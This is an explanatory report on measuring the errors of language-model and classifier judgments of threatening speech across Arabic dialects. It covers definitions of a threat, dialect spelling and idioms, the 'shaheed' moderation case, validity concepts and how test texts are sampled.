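# Measuring How LLM Judgments of Threatening Speech Err Across Languages and Dialects

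## Threat judgments, error rates and the varieties of Arabic

Social media platforms and other organisations use language models to decide whether a message is a threat, meaning a statement that the speaker, or someone the speaker acts with, intends to harm a person or group. Other definitions exist, and the choice of definition changes how some messages are labelled. The models make mistakes, and the frequency and type of mistake can vary by language or dialect. Researchers measure these differences by running a model on messages that people have already labelled and counting its errors separately for each language or dialect. Arabic is useful for studying this problem because its speakers write a formal standard, many regional dialects, and mixtures of these with French or English, in two alphabets.

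The night before a derby, a football fan might send a friend who supports the other club the single word اذبحك (*adhbahak*), "I slaughter you". Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020), in *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, searched Arabic Twitter for two weeks for 286 such phrases, each with "I" or "we" as the subject, a violent verb, and "you" as the object. *Adhbahak* turned up most often. They labelled about 5,000 of the tweets by hand and judged 3,636 of them harmless, close to three in four. Many were figures of speech, mostly from sport, where "slaughter" means win, or from romance, where "burn" means longing. Their rules were to label sporting threats harmless, but to label a one-word threat dangerous if nothing else in the tweet clarified it. The right label for the fan's message therefore depends on the match, which a system that receives only the one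 word can't know about.

A classifier gives the message a score between 0 and 1, roughly an estimate of how likely it is to be a threat. The system flags every message that scores above a threshold the operator has chosen, so a score of 0.83 would be flagged if the threshold were 0.70. The operator also decides what happens to flagged messages. According to *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), Facebook moves suspected terrorist posts with high scores to the front of the queue for human review, and when its software's confidence is very high, the software can remove a post or cut its reach without waiting for a person.

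Human review is of limited help when moderators must decide quickly or don't know a post's dialect. One TikTok moderator told Elswah about a workload of roughly 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each decision. Moderators also received posts from any Arab country, regardless of their own dialect. Meta (2025) reports that since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts first to reviewers likely to understand the dialect.

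### Two kinds of error

The flag on the fan's message is a false positive, a non-threat that the system treats as a threat. A false negative is a real threat that the system misses. In one tweet that Alshehri and colleagues labelled dangerous, the writer asks for the other person's address in order to come round, kill them and then dissect them. If a model scores this tweet at 0.4, the system does not flag it.

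The counts below are invented. A system has read 1,000 messages in each of two varieties, and 100 of the messages in each variety are real threats. A variety is any distinct form of a language, whether a standard, a dialect or a mixed form.

| | Variety A | Variety B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Threats missed (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| Non-threats flagged (false positives) | 45 | 135 |
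| Non-threats passed | 855 | 765 |
| False negative rate | 10 of 100 = 10% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 45 of 900 = 5% | 135 of 900 = 15% |

The false negative rate is the share of real threats that the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of non-threats that it flags. A difference between two language groups in either rate is an error disparity. Here the groups differ by 20 percentage points in the false negative rate and 10 in the false positive rate. In ordinary traffic, threats are much rarer than one message in ten, so a larger share of the flags is wrong than the table suggests.

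In judgments of threats, as in judgments of hate speech, false positives and false negatives harm different people. A false positive harms the speaker, who may lose a post or an account, or in the worst case get a visit from the police. Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of *shaheed*, "martyr", a word of respect for the dead that automated moderation has often treated as support for terrorism. A false negative harms the target, who gets no protection and may never learn that a system checked the message and passed it. The false negatives that worry Haj Ahmed and colleagues are slurs that only people from one region would recognise.

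A system can be too harsh on a group and too lenient on it at the same time. In the simpler case, scores in one dialect run high, so false positives rise and misses fall, and a higher threshold for that dialect corrects much of the error. Variety B in the table has a worse problem, because its scores separate threats from everything else poorly. Raising the threshold for B would add to its 30 missed threats and lowering it would add to its 135 false alarms, so no threshold gets B down to A's rates on both counts.

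North African participants in Elswah's focus groups said that platforms took down harmless posts while leaving harmful ones up. In her survey of 111 users in Tunisia, Algeria and Morocco, about 40% said a platform had removed or restricted something of theirs, and about half of those who had reported other people's posts were unhappy with the response. The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's conduct in May 2021 and also found that the company had wrongly removed some posts and wrongly left others up, in both Arabic and Hebrew. Elswah's figures are based on what users believe, and a user whose post was removed cannot easily tell whether the platform made a mistake or applied a rule the user dislikes. The figures are good evidence that both complaints exist in one population, but they do not give a reliable rate for either error.

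### Three kinds of system

An encoder classifier is a smaller language model that developers train on labelled examples to assign one of a fixed set of labels. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trained one such model, MARBERTv2, to sort requests to chatbots into safe and unsafe. MARBERTv2 had already learned from about a billion Arabic tweets. That first stage teaches the model how people write, and the labelled examples teach it what the labels mean. If few of those examples are in Moroccan Arabic, the model has to rely on what it learned from examples in other varieties. An encoder classifier gives a probability for each label, so the operator can set a threshold and adjust it.

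An LLM judge is a general language model that receives an instruction ("Does this message threaten anyone?") and the message. It needs no training for the task, though operators often put some worked examples in the prompt. They can also include a definition of a threat or the rest of the conversation, which would have helped the football fan. Because a bare "yes" has no score to which operators could apply a threshold, the wording of the prompt determines how readily the judge flags a message, and a small change may move both error rates. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, report two recurrent weaknesses in LLM detectors of toxic language: their confidence does not match how often they are right, and their judgments fit some cultures better than others.

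The third design, translate-then-classify, translates the message into another language, usually English, and classifies the translation. This lets an operator use English classifiers, which are more mature than those for other languages. But the classifier receives only the translation, so it cannot correct for meaning that was lost or added. Dan and colleagues single out dialect and mixed-language text as cases where meaning shifts in translation.

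In the best-known failure of this kind, humans made the threat judgment. In October 2017 a Palestinian worker posted a photograph on Facebook with the word يصبحهم, a colloquial way to wish people good morning. Facebook's translation software rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man, and no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post beforehand, according to the newspaper account discussed in *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017). *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) also reports confirmation from a police spokeswoman.

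Language Log's readers offered several explanations for the mistranslation. The greeting is one letter away from يذبحهم, "he will slaughter them", the same verb the fan used. Dropping a letter from the greeting gives a different word that can mean "hurt". Some dictionaries also list an obscure sense of the greeting's own verb, "to attack in the morning", which one commenter had never come across. The readers did not settle which explanation was right. Any of these would be a misreading of a colloquial word, which an Arabic speaker could have corrected in seconds.

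### The varieties of Arabic

More than 420 million people speak Arabic natively. They learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal language of newspapers and official documents, at school, but speak a regional dialect at home. These dialects, which people also use on social media, include Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan, Palestine), Gulf and Moroccan, and are together called Dialectal Arabic. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater point out in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) that most speakers largely understand MSA, that speakers of different dialects do not always understand one another, and that online posts typically mix MSA and dialect.

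Dialects can differ greatly from MSA even in everyday sentences. For *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026), native speakers put the same school arithmetic problems into MSA and five dialects. In one problem, about a farmer's weekly earnings from eggs, "how much" is كم (*kam*) in MSA, قديش (*gaddesh*) in Jordanian and شحال (*shhal*) in Moroccan, and the Moroccan version takes its word for "week", سيمانا (*simana*), from French. Eleven language models solved an average of 70% of the problems in MSA and 55% in Moroccan. The gap was smaller for the strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, which solved 90% in MSA and 84% in Moroccan. The arithmetic was identical, so the wording accounts for at least part of the drop.

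Vocabulary can cause a model to miss threats or to flag harmless messages. Alshehri and colleagues listed 57 verbs that Arabic speakers use for physical harm, only 30 of which belong to MSA. One of the most common phrases in their search was اديك, from Egyptian and Gulf usage, which ordinarily means "I give you" but can also mean "I hit you". A model that has learned only the first meaning will miss the threat, and one that has learned the second from threat data may flag an offer to lend a friend money. The same word can also mean different things in neighbouring countries. Elswah gives the example of قرعة (*qar'a*), which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia, so a message about hitting someone over the head with a *qar'a* has a different meaning in each country.

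Writers of Arabic normally leave out the short vowels. *Morphosyntactic Tagging with Pre-trained Language Models for Arabic and its Dialects* (2021) gives the example of كتب, which can be *katab*, "to write", or *kutub*, "books". The verb سيقتل is a bigger problem for judging threats, because it can be *sa-yaqtul*, "he will kill", or *sa-yuqtal*, "he will be killed". Someone who posts it about a brother may be boasting of what the brother will do or begging for help to save him. The rest of the message usually settles the meaning for a human reader, and often for a model too, but short messages provide very little context.

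Spelling is a separate difficulty because the dialects have no official orthography. People spell words roughly as they hear them or borrow the nearest MSA form. Abo Mokh and colleagues reproduce an earlier count of more than twenty spellings of one Egyptian word meaning "he does not say it". The most common spelling had about 26,000 search results and the rarest had ten or fewer. Al-Haff, Jarrar and colleagues (2022) note in *Curras + Baladi* that one person writing Levantine Arabic may spell a word two ways in the same sentence. The verb "kill" is قتل in MSA but sometimes أتل in Egyptian and Levantine, because many speakers of those dialects do not pronounce the first consonant as a *q*. A model trained on few examples of the second spelling may fail to recognise the verb. Models may also miss negation. In the Egyptian word above, part of the "not" is a prefix that some writers detach and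 others shorten to a single letter. A model that misses that letter in a message about killing reverses the meaning. Some users also misspell on purpose to get past moderation, for example by leaving the dots off letters.

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. It spread on devices and platforms that handled Arabic script badly, and people still use it for informal texting in every dialect. The digits stand for consonants that the Latin alphabet lacks, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح, so the fan's message could become *adba7ak*. Software that detects the language before choosing a classifier may treat this as misspelt English, send it to an English model and return a low score. That score would be correct for the fan's message only by chance, and it would be a false negative if the writer meant the threat.

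Code-switching is the mixing of two languages or varieties within one message or conversation. An invented Moroccan version of the fan's message begins and ends in French: *demain ndb7ek f le match*, "tomorrow I slaughter you in the match". The violent word is Arabic, and the words that make it harmless are French. A model that is strong in Arabic and weak in French may therefore classify the message as a threat, while one with the opposite strengths may miss the violent word and treat the message as a plan to watch football.

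### Evidence on threats and on neighbouring concepts

Very little research tests any of this on threats. Alshehri and colleagues wrote in 2020 that earlier work had mostly treated threats as a part of abusive or hateful language. In their own experiment, the best encoder classifier reached a macro-F1 of about 60 out of 100, compared with 37 for a system that called everything harmless. (F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the labels.) But before training and testing, they deleted the threatening phrases they had used to find the tweets. The score therefore measures only how well a 2020 model could judge from the surrounding words, and it combines all the dialects.

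Newer Arabic benchmarks are larger and measure other things. *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 35 teams classified hateful memes and unsafe requests to chatbots. One of the unsafe requests asks how to send a colleague threatening messages anonymously. A chatbot should refuse this request, but the request is not itself a threat. Conversely, "I slaughter you", sent in earnest to a neighbour, is a threat but need not be hate speech, because it attacks no protected group.

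Zaghouani and colleagues come closest to a comparison across dialects, with a collection of 24,051 chatbot requests in MSA and five dialects. MARBERTv2, an encoder they trained on nearly 17,000 of these requests, scored 0.95 in macro-F1 at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Four LLM judges, given 14 examples in the prompt, scored between 0.70 and 0.74. These judges were small open models, far behind the leading ones, and lacked MARBERTv2's training on the collection, so the result doesn't show that encoders beat LLM judges in general. A simple classifier built on counts of words and letter sequences scored 0.93, which suggests that vocabulary alone sorts most of this dataset.

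MARBERTv2's macro-F1 was at least 0.95 on every dialect except Moroccan, where it was 0.85. Some of the high scores overstate how well the model detects unsafe requests. All the safe Algerian and Palestinian requests concern adult content, and none of the unsafe ones do, so a classifier could separate them by topic. MSA and Syrian are fairer comparisons because their safe and unsafe requests share topics such as self-harm and harassment, as the Moroccan ones do. The model scored 0.96 on both, so the Moroccan drop looks real. Macro-F1 combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't show whether the model made more of one or the other on Moroccan. A model that classifies Moroccan requests poorly will probably classify Moroccan threats poorly too, but we can't estimate from the 0.85 how many of those threats it would miss.

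## Deciding what counts as a threat

Error rates are measured against human labels, which depend on how the labellers defined a threat. For example, flagging the common Arabic curse الله يكسر إيدك (*allah yiksir idak*), "may God break your hand", is correct if wishes for harm count as threats, but a false positive if only harm the speaker intends to do counts. Suppose the labellers use the narrower definition, such curses make up 27 of the 900 non-threats in one dialect and 90 of the 900 in another, and the system flags them all. The curses then add 3 percentage points to the false positive rate in the first dialect and 10 in the second. If the labellers had counted curses as threats, the same system would not show this 7-point difference.

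### Speech that resembles a threat

A threat, in the sense used so far, is a stated intention to do harm. Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as their religion or ethnicity, and hate speech labels usually record the target. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025), for example, sorts tweets by whether they target religion, gender, politics, ethnicity or origin. The label "religion" would fit both an insult to a faith and a threat to burn down a mosque.

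Toxicity is broader still, and Dan and colleagues use the word for everything from slurs and profanity to sarcasm and condescension. But a threat can be polite. "Your daughter's school finishes at two, doesn't it?" contains no toxic words, yet a parent who gets this message from a stranger after a quarrel will probably call the police.

Incitement urges other people to do harm. "Burn his shop down", shouted to a crowd, is incitement, while "we'll burn your shop down" is a threat to the shopkeeper. Praise of violence is usually about past harm, and the speaker doesn't have to promise more.

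A wish or curse expresses a hope that harm will come but doesn't commit anyone to causing it. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from a threat. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including "Die" and "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." Neither states an intention to harm her, but a Colorado trial court considered all the circumstances, including hints that he had been watching her, and found that the messages amounted to a threat. A system that reads one message at a time would miss that context.

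### A linguistic, a legal and a platform definition

Alshehri and colleagues start from a dictionary definition of a threat as a statement that one intends to hurt someone in retribution for something done or not done. They take two elements from the linguist Bruce Fraser, that the speaker intends to commit an act and that the speaker believes the act is bad for the person addressed. They then narrow this to physical harm and exclude teasing. Both of Fraser's elements are in the speaker's mind, so a labeller has to guess at them from the text. The retribution wording also fits their labels badly, since they count a tweet consisting only of "I slaughter you" as dangerous even though it gives no reason.

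Under American law, whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court majority described a "true threat" as a serious expression conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The word "true" excludes jokes and exaggeration, such as "I am going to kill you for showing up late". To convict someone, the state must also prove that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the words as threatening violence. The Court set aside the ruling that had upheld Counterman's conviction because Colorado had not had to prove this. For labelling messages, only the definition of a true threat is much use, because a text rarely shows what its sender knew about how it would sound.

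Context can also mean that very explicit wording doesn't count as a threat. The Free Speech Center recounts the case of an 18-year-old who told an anti-war rally that if he were ever forced to carry a gun, he would aim it first at President Johnson. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that this was political hyperbole.

A test based on what a statement conveys does not specify whose understanding counts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised this problem in a separate opinion, which FindLaw publishes with the judgment. She wrote that norms for angry exaggeration vary greatly between communities, and that outsiders are more likely to misread the language of religious and cultural minorities. A moderator from the Gulf, for example, may understand an Egyptian's message to a cousin differently than the cousin does. A labelling guide that adopts the legal test should therefore require labellers to read a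 statement as its recipient would.

Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy is much wider. It covers any statement or image representing an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target, so it includes incitement and many wishes. Meta removes death threats against anyone. It removes threats of serious injury to private individuals whether or not they are credible, but removes those against public figures only if they are credible. It allows less severe threats in the context of contact sports. For a veiled threat, Meta requires both a threatening signal, such as implied knowledge of where someone lives, and a contextual signal, such as a report from the target. Meta could therefore remove the polite question about the daughter's school once the parent reported it.

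"I hope someone breaks your hand", sent to a neighbour, divides the three definitions. The table adds two messages for comparison.

| Message | Alshehri and colleagues | US true-threat test | Meta's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hope someone breaks your hand", to a neighbour | No, the speaker states no intention | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, hopes for violence count |
| *Adhbahak* ("I slaughter you") and nothing else, from a football fan to a friend | Yes, under their rule for one-word tweets | No, the friend takes it as a joke | Yes on the wording, because the sports exception covers only less severe threats |
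| "I'll break your hand if you park here again", in earnest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Meta reviewer might still leave the fan's message up, since the company also tries to account for casual and non-serious speech. The curse asking God to break someone's hand is harder to classify, because the policy has no rule for wishes that God harm someone. An auditor who scored Meta's system against labels based on the American test would count many correct applications of Meta's policy as false positives.

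### What the largest Arabic threat study labelled

Alshehri and colleagues built their search from 57 verbs, which the three native speakers who ran the project listed from their own knowledge. Fifty of the verbs literally mean physical harm. The other seven become violent when combined with certain words, as when "pluck" or "mark" is used with a word for the head or face. The list covers dialects unevenly. Fifty of the 57 verbs are used in the Gulf, 39 in Egypt, and 34 each in the Levant and the Maghreb.

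They first considered phrases such as "he breaks him", but a manual search suggested that those with a third-person subject were almost never threats. They therefore limited the final 286 phrases to those in which the speaker addresses the victim. This makes the search efficient, but it excludes "I'll kill your brother", which is a threat by any of the definitions above. They also left out milder phrases such as "I push you", which people more often use figuratively.

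The search returned 2.8 million tweets. Two of the researchers, both native speakers, labelled a random thousand of them as dangerous or safe and reached a kappa of 0.57. Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each researcher called about 27% of the tweets dangerous, chance alone would give 61% agreement, and a kappa of 0.57 means that they agreed on about 83% of the tweets and disagreed on roughly one in six.

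They then discussed the problem over several sessions, wrote rules, added about 4,000 tweets and revised the cases on which they differed. Kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.90. The increase shows that two colleagues can learn to apply the same rules, but they revised their disagreements before calculating the second figure, so it is weak evidence of whether a third speaker would agree. The first figure is a better measure of how clear the tweets were to begin with.

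Of the final 5,011 tweets, 1,375 (about 27%) were judged dangerous, so a system that flagged every tweet containing one of the phrases would have been wrong nearly three times out of four. The 27% applies only to tweets that contain one of the phrases, so it doesn't measure how common threats are on Arabic Twitter.

Under the rules, sporting threats counted as safe and unexplained one-word threats counted as dangerous. Other rules covered tone. A threat with a pleasant emoji was safe, and one with an unpleasant emoji was dangerous. A threat softened by a question mark or a word like "probably" was dangerous unless it came with friendly language or a friendly emoji.

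The emoji rule is sensible for most banter, but anyone can add a smiling face to a real threat, and a model trained on these labels would learn to treat that threat as harmless. The sport rule has a similar gap, because a fan who tells a referee after a match that "we will slaughter you" may mean it, even though the subject is football.

Counting ambiguous messages as dangerous is harder to defend. A missed threat can lead to a death, while a false alarm may take only a minute of a reviewer's time, but an operator can allow for that by lowering the threshold for a flag, and can change the threshold later. If the labels already favour caution, a model that correctly judges a bare *adhbahak* to be a joke is scored as making a false negative. The study's figures also suggest that a bare phrase is more likely to be harmless than not. Before training their models, the researchers deleted the search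 phrases and dropped the 566 tweets that had fewer than two words left. They had labelled 411 of those tweets safe. A sender who adds no laugh or emoji may be somewhat more likely to mean the threat, but hardly by enough to reverse those odds.

Only 155 of the dropped tweets were labeled dangerous, so the rule probably accounts for at most about a tenth of all dangerous labels. It could still distort a comparison between dialects. If young men in one country tease each other with one-word threats and those in another prefer whole sentences, the first country's dialect will appear to contain more threats, and a model that understands the teasing will appear to miss threats.

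The best model's score is out of date because it came from an early multilingual encoder that had learned its Arabic from Wikipedia. However, no newer public Arabic dataset labelled specifically for threats appears to have replaced the labelled tweets. Even the "Harming Others" category in the collection by Zaghouani and colleagues consists of requests to chatbots.

### Arabic phrases that don't mean what they say

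Several of the 286 phrases are idioms. Nobody means اشرب من دمك, "I drink from your blood", literally, but a speaker may use it to announce revenge, or an exasperated parent may shout it at a child. A labeller has to ignore the literal meaning and decide whether the speaker is serious. The Levantine Arabic phrase تقبرني (*to'borni*), "may you bury me", also refers to death, but it is an endearment. The speaker hopes to die first and never have to live without the other person.

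Religious phrases need as much care. An oath can strengthen a threat, as in one tweet that Alshehri and colleagues labelled dangerous, where the writer swears by the Lord of the great throne that war is coming and that "we will burn you down". But people also swear by God when they insist on paying for dinner, so an oath alone is not evidence of violence. Many people say حسبي الله ونعم الوكيل, roughly "God is enough for me, and the best to rely on", when someone has wronged them. The phrase leaves the matter to God, but an outsider who reads it in an angry exchange could take it for a warning.

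Even the published examples of dangerous tweets are ambiguous. In one, an Egyptian writer tells somebody not to talk that way "or else I hit you", and then scoffs at the idea of marrying four women. The tweet is worded as a conditional threat, but it could easily be a joke between husband and wife.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta let a single word, *shaheed* (شهيد), decide whether a post counted as praise for someone it had designated as dangerous. The rule came from its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, so it concerned praise of violence, not threats. Meta keeps an unpublished list of designated people and groups, based partly on US government lists. It presumed that anyone who called a listed person *shaheed* was praising them, because the word is usually translated into English as "martyr". It therefore removed even news reports and neutral discussion, which its rules otherwise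 allowed. Meta said the word probably led to more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms.

In March 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, advised Meta to drop the presumption in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*. The Board pointed out that people also use the word for victims of terrorism, for people who die in disasters and as a first name. Under the old rule, Meta would have removed a resident's complaint about the state of a road named after a designated *shaheed*. The Board advised removing a post only if it broke another rule or carried a signal of violence, meaning a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to a designated attack.

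After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Board commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. The researchers could see only posts that were still up, so the count omits any that Meta had already removed for supporting Hamas. The analysis is good evidence that most uses of the word are harmless, but it probably understates the share that support Hamas.

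In *Shaheed*, CyberWell, a campaign group that had submitted its own data to the Board, objected that the looser policy would let prohibited content stay online. The Board accepted that some extremists use the word to glorify killers and that individual attackers have sought martyrdom. But it found no research showing that the word causes violence, and judged the harm to ordinary speech more certain.

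Meta tested the Board's three signals on real posts and accepted them in July 2024, as it reports in *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"*. It declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy in each language. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*, updated in August 2025, reports that the Board's data team later found a 19.5% rise after the change in the daily number of posts that contained the word and were seen more than 50,000 times. The rise is consistent with a looser rule, but news events also affect how often people write the word, and the count doesn't show how many of the extra posts were harmless.

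Error rates can't reveal a fault in the definition when the labels share it. A classifier that followed the old rule perfectly would have had a false positive rate of zero against labels based on that rule and would still have removed the complaint about the road.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences to the study of fairness in computer systems. Researchers can't directly observe a construct, such as a teacher's effectiveness or the seriousness of a threat, so they have to infer it from things they can observe. This inference often introduces unfairness. One of the paper's examples is a health-care model that estimated patients' need for care from the cost of their past care. Black patients had poorer access to care,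 so they had cost less than other patients with the same level of need, and only 18% of the patients the model selected for extra help were Black.

Reliability is a separate requirement from validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to LLM judges, treats random error as a reliability problem and systematic error as a validity problem. A judge that flags *adhbahak* one day and passes it the next is unreliable. If it always flags *adhbahak*, regardless of who sends it to whom, it is reliable but often wrong, which is a validity problem.

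**Content validity** means that the test covers the whole concept and nothing else. A perfect score on the 286 phrases would show nothing about veiled threats or threats against a third person. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found such weaknesses to be common. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the benchmarks had any evidence of validity. The paper recommends measuring the parts of a compound concept separately. For threats, labellers could record whether the message refers to future harm, who would do the harm, who would suffer it and whether the recipient would take it seriously. An auditor could then use one set of answers to work out most labels under Fraser's definition, the American test or Meta's policy, and check whether a gap between dialects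 remains when the definition changes.

**Convergent validity** is agreement with other good measures of the same thing, such as the judgments of experienced threat assessors who speak the dialect. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly tested measure gives a false sense of security. For example, two LLM judges trained mostly on English may agree only because both mistakenly take *adhbahak* literally.

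A test also needs **discriminant validity**, meaning that it doesn't measure something other than threat. Scores should not rise merely because a message is rude, religious or in Moroccan Arabic. Alshehri and colleagues added tweets labelled offensive to their training data, on the assumption that dangerous speech is a kind of offensive speech, and their best model's macro-F1 fell from 59.6 to 54.1. The drop is indirect evidence that the two concepts differ enough for examples of one to make a model worse at detecting the other. A direct check would use vulgar messages that contain no threat and polite messages that do contain one, written in every dialect under test.

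**Predictive validity** concerns whether scores predict relevant facts that were not used to produce them. Later violence is a poor fact to use, because a person who threatens a neighbour and never acts has still made a threat. Whether the recipient was frightened or asked for help is closer to the concept of a threat. Police records have the same weakness as the health-care costs, because people who distrust the police report less to them, and distrust may vary between the communities that speak each dialect.

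**Consequential validity** concerns the effects of using the scores. The Supreme Court worried that speakers unsure of the law would censor their own lawful speech, and the Oversight Board feared the same of journalists who had to report on designated groups. If Arabic speakers learn to avoid violent idioms or disguise their spelling, the classifier will receive messages unlike those its developers tested it on. Whether a test is valid enough also depends on the official decision it is used for, since a score good enough to order a review queue may be far too weak to justify an arrest.

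### Measurement invariance across dialects

All of these checks can come out well for Arabic as a whole and fail for one dialect. Measurement invariance is the condition that the same score means the same thing in every group. Educational testers have long treated this as a matter of fairness, and the National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) gives the example of a test that systematically underestimates what members of one group know. For a threat classifier, invariance means that the chance of a flag depends on how serious the message is and, once seriousness is fixed, not on the dialect:

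P(flag | seriousness, dialect) = P(flag | seriousness)

Meta's old rule on *shaheed* broke this condition. The company illustrated its ban on praise with a sentence calling a convicted terrorist a "martyr", and used *shaheed* in the Arabic translation. The Board observed that "martyr" has a narrower range of meanings than *shaheed*. The rule therefore caught mostly praise in English, but in Arabic it also caught a great deal of mourning, reporting and ordinary naming.

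Testers look for such failures by analyzing differential item functioning. They compare people from different groups who have the same overall ability, and look for questions on which their results still differ. For example, if two groups of pupils are equally good at arithmetic but one does worse on a question about cricket scores, the question is measuring knowledge of cricket as well as arithmetic.

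To apply it to dialects, speakers would first rate each message for seriousness, say from 1 for plainly harmless to 5 for plainly a serious threat. The analyst then fits a logistic regression to the system's decisions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·s + c·g + d·s·g

Here p is the probability of a flag, s is the seriousness rating, and g is 0 for a message in MSA and 1 for one in Moroccan Arabic. If c and d are both zero, equally serious messages are equally likely to be flagged in either variety. If d is zero and c is positive, the odds of a flag are higher for Moroccan messages by the same factor at every level of seriousness. A value of 0.7 for c would roughly double the odds, and a higher threshold for Moroccan could correct this. If d is not zero, the gap changes with seriousness. For example, the system might flag 8% of MSA messages and 20% of Moroccan ones at a rating of 2, but 85% and 60%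 at a rating of 4. It would then flag too many Moroccan jokes and too few Moroccan threats, and no single threshold for Moroccan could correct both errors.

Comparing false positive rates directly can't distinguish these cases from a difference in the messages themselves. If harmless Moroccan Arabic messages include more violent banter than harmless MSA messages, which mostly come from news and official texts, Moroccan Arabic will have the higher false positive rate even under a system that treats equally serious messages alike. The raw difference in rates still matters because Moroccan Arabic speakers bear the extra mistakes, and the regression helps show where that difference comes from.

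The method depends on the seriousness ratings being comparable. If Moroccan raters give a phrase a 2 and Egyptian raters give its Egyptian equivalent a 3, the regression will show bias in a system that has none, or hide bias that exists. One safeguard is to have people who know both varieties well rate a shared set of messages, then use their ratings to align the two scales. But even these raters may hear a threat as more serious in one variety than in the other. Statistical adjustment can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the words mean.

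## Collecting real texts from each language and dialect

An error rate depends on both the system and the messages used to test it. The same classifier might flag 1% of harmless Moroccan messages from an ordinary day and 30% of those about a football derby, and both figures would be correct. To compare error rates for Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, a researcher has to choose the messages in the same way for both, but few public Arabic datasets were built this way.

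### The population and the source

The test texts should resemble the messages that the system will process. A platform that moderates comments from every Arab country needs texts from all of them. A company that scans its Casablanca staff's chats needs texts in Moroccan Arabic and French, and would learn little from a test on Syrian tweets.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, found 12 usable Arabic hate speech datasets, 11 of them made up entirely of tweets. They used geotags and profile locations to work out which countries the users behind about 247,000 tweets came from. Jordan was heavily overrepresented, mainly because the largest dataset had deliberately sampled users there, while Egypt, Algeria and Iraq were underrepresented. A model could therefore score well on these datasets and still perform poorly on Arabic from Algeria.

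The source also determines which threats are missing. Public posts exclude private messages and anything moderators have already removed. Suppose moderators catch most blunt threats in Egyptian Arabic but few in Moroccan Arabic. The Egyptian threats still online will then be mostly subtle ones, and a classifier will seem to miss more threats in Egyptian because the platform moderates it better. Collecting posts soon after they appear avoids most of this problem. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used tweets that another project had saved ten minutes after posting.

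### Random or keyword sampling

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 for each of eight languages, including Arabic, and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. If threats also made up 0.7% of Moroccan messages, a researcher would have to label about 43,000 messages to find 300 threats.

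Searching for keywords is much cheaper. *Hate speech detection with ADHAR* (Charfi, Besghaier et al., 2024) describes a dataset of 4,240 tweets in MSA and four regional dialects. The researchers searched for 10 to 20 hateful keywords for each combination of dialect and topic, along with everyday words typical of the dialect. *L-HSAB* (Mulki, Haddad et al., 2019) presents 5,846 Syrian and Lebanese tweets, collected by searching for the names of groups that attract abuse, such as refugees and the Druze, and from the timelines of politicians, activists and television presenters.

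A keyword search, like the phrase search behind the Arabic threat tweets, can't find a message that contains none of the keywords, so the test can't show whether the system would catch such a message. The choice of keywords can also create or hide a gap between dialects. Moroccan will look harder to classify than Egyptian if the Moroccan list has recent slang and the Egyptian list has blunt words that every model recognizes. If the Moroccan list has only blunt words, a real weakness on Moroccan slang will stay hidden.

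Collecting texts by keyword or timeline also narrows the range of topics. Haj Ahmed and colleagues counted more than 1,000 mentions of one Lebanese politician, Gebran Bassil, in L-HSAB. They warn that a model trained on it may misjudge other Levantine speakers. For example, *za'ran*, "thugs", is a strong insult in Lebanon but a weaker one in Syria, so the model might flag a fairly mild Syrian remark.

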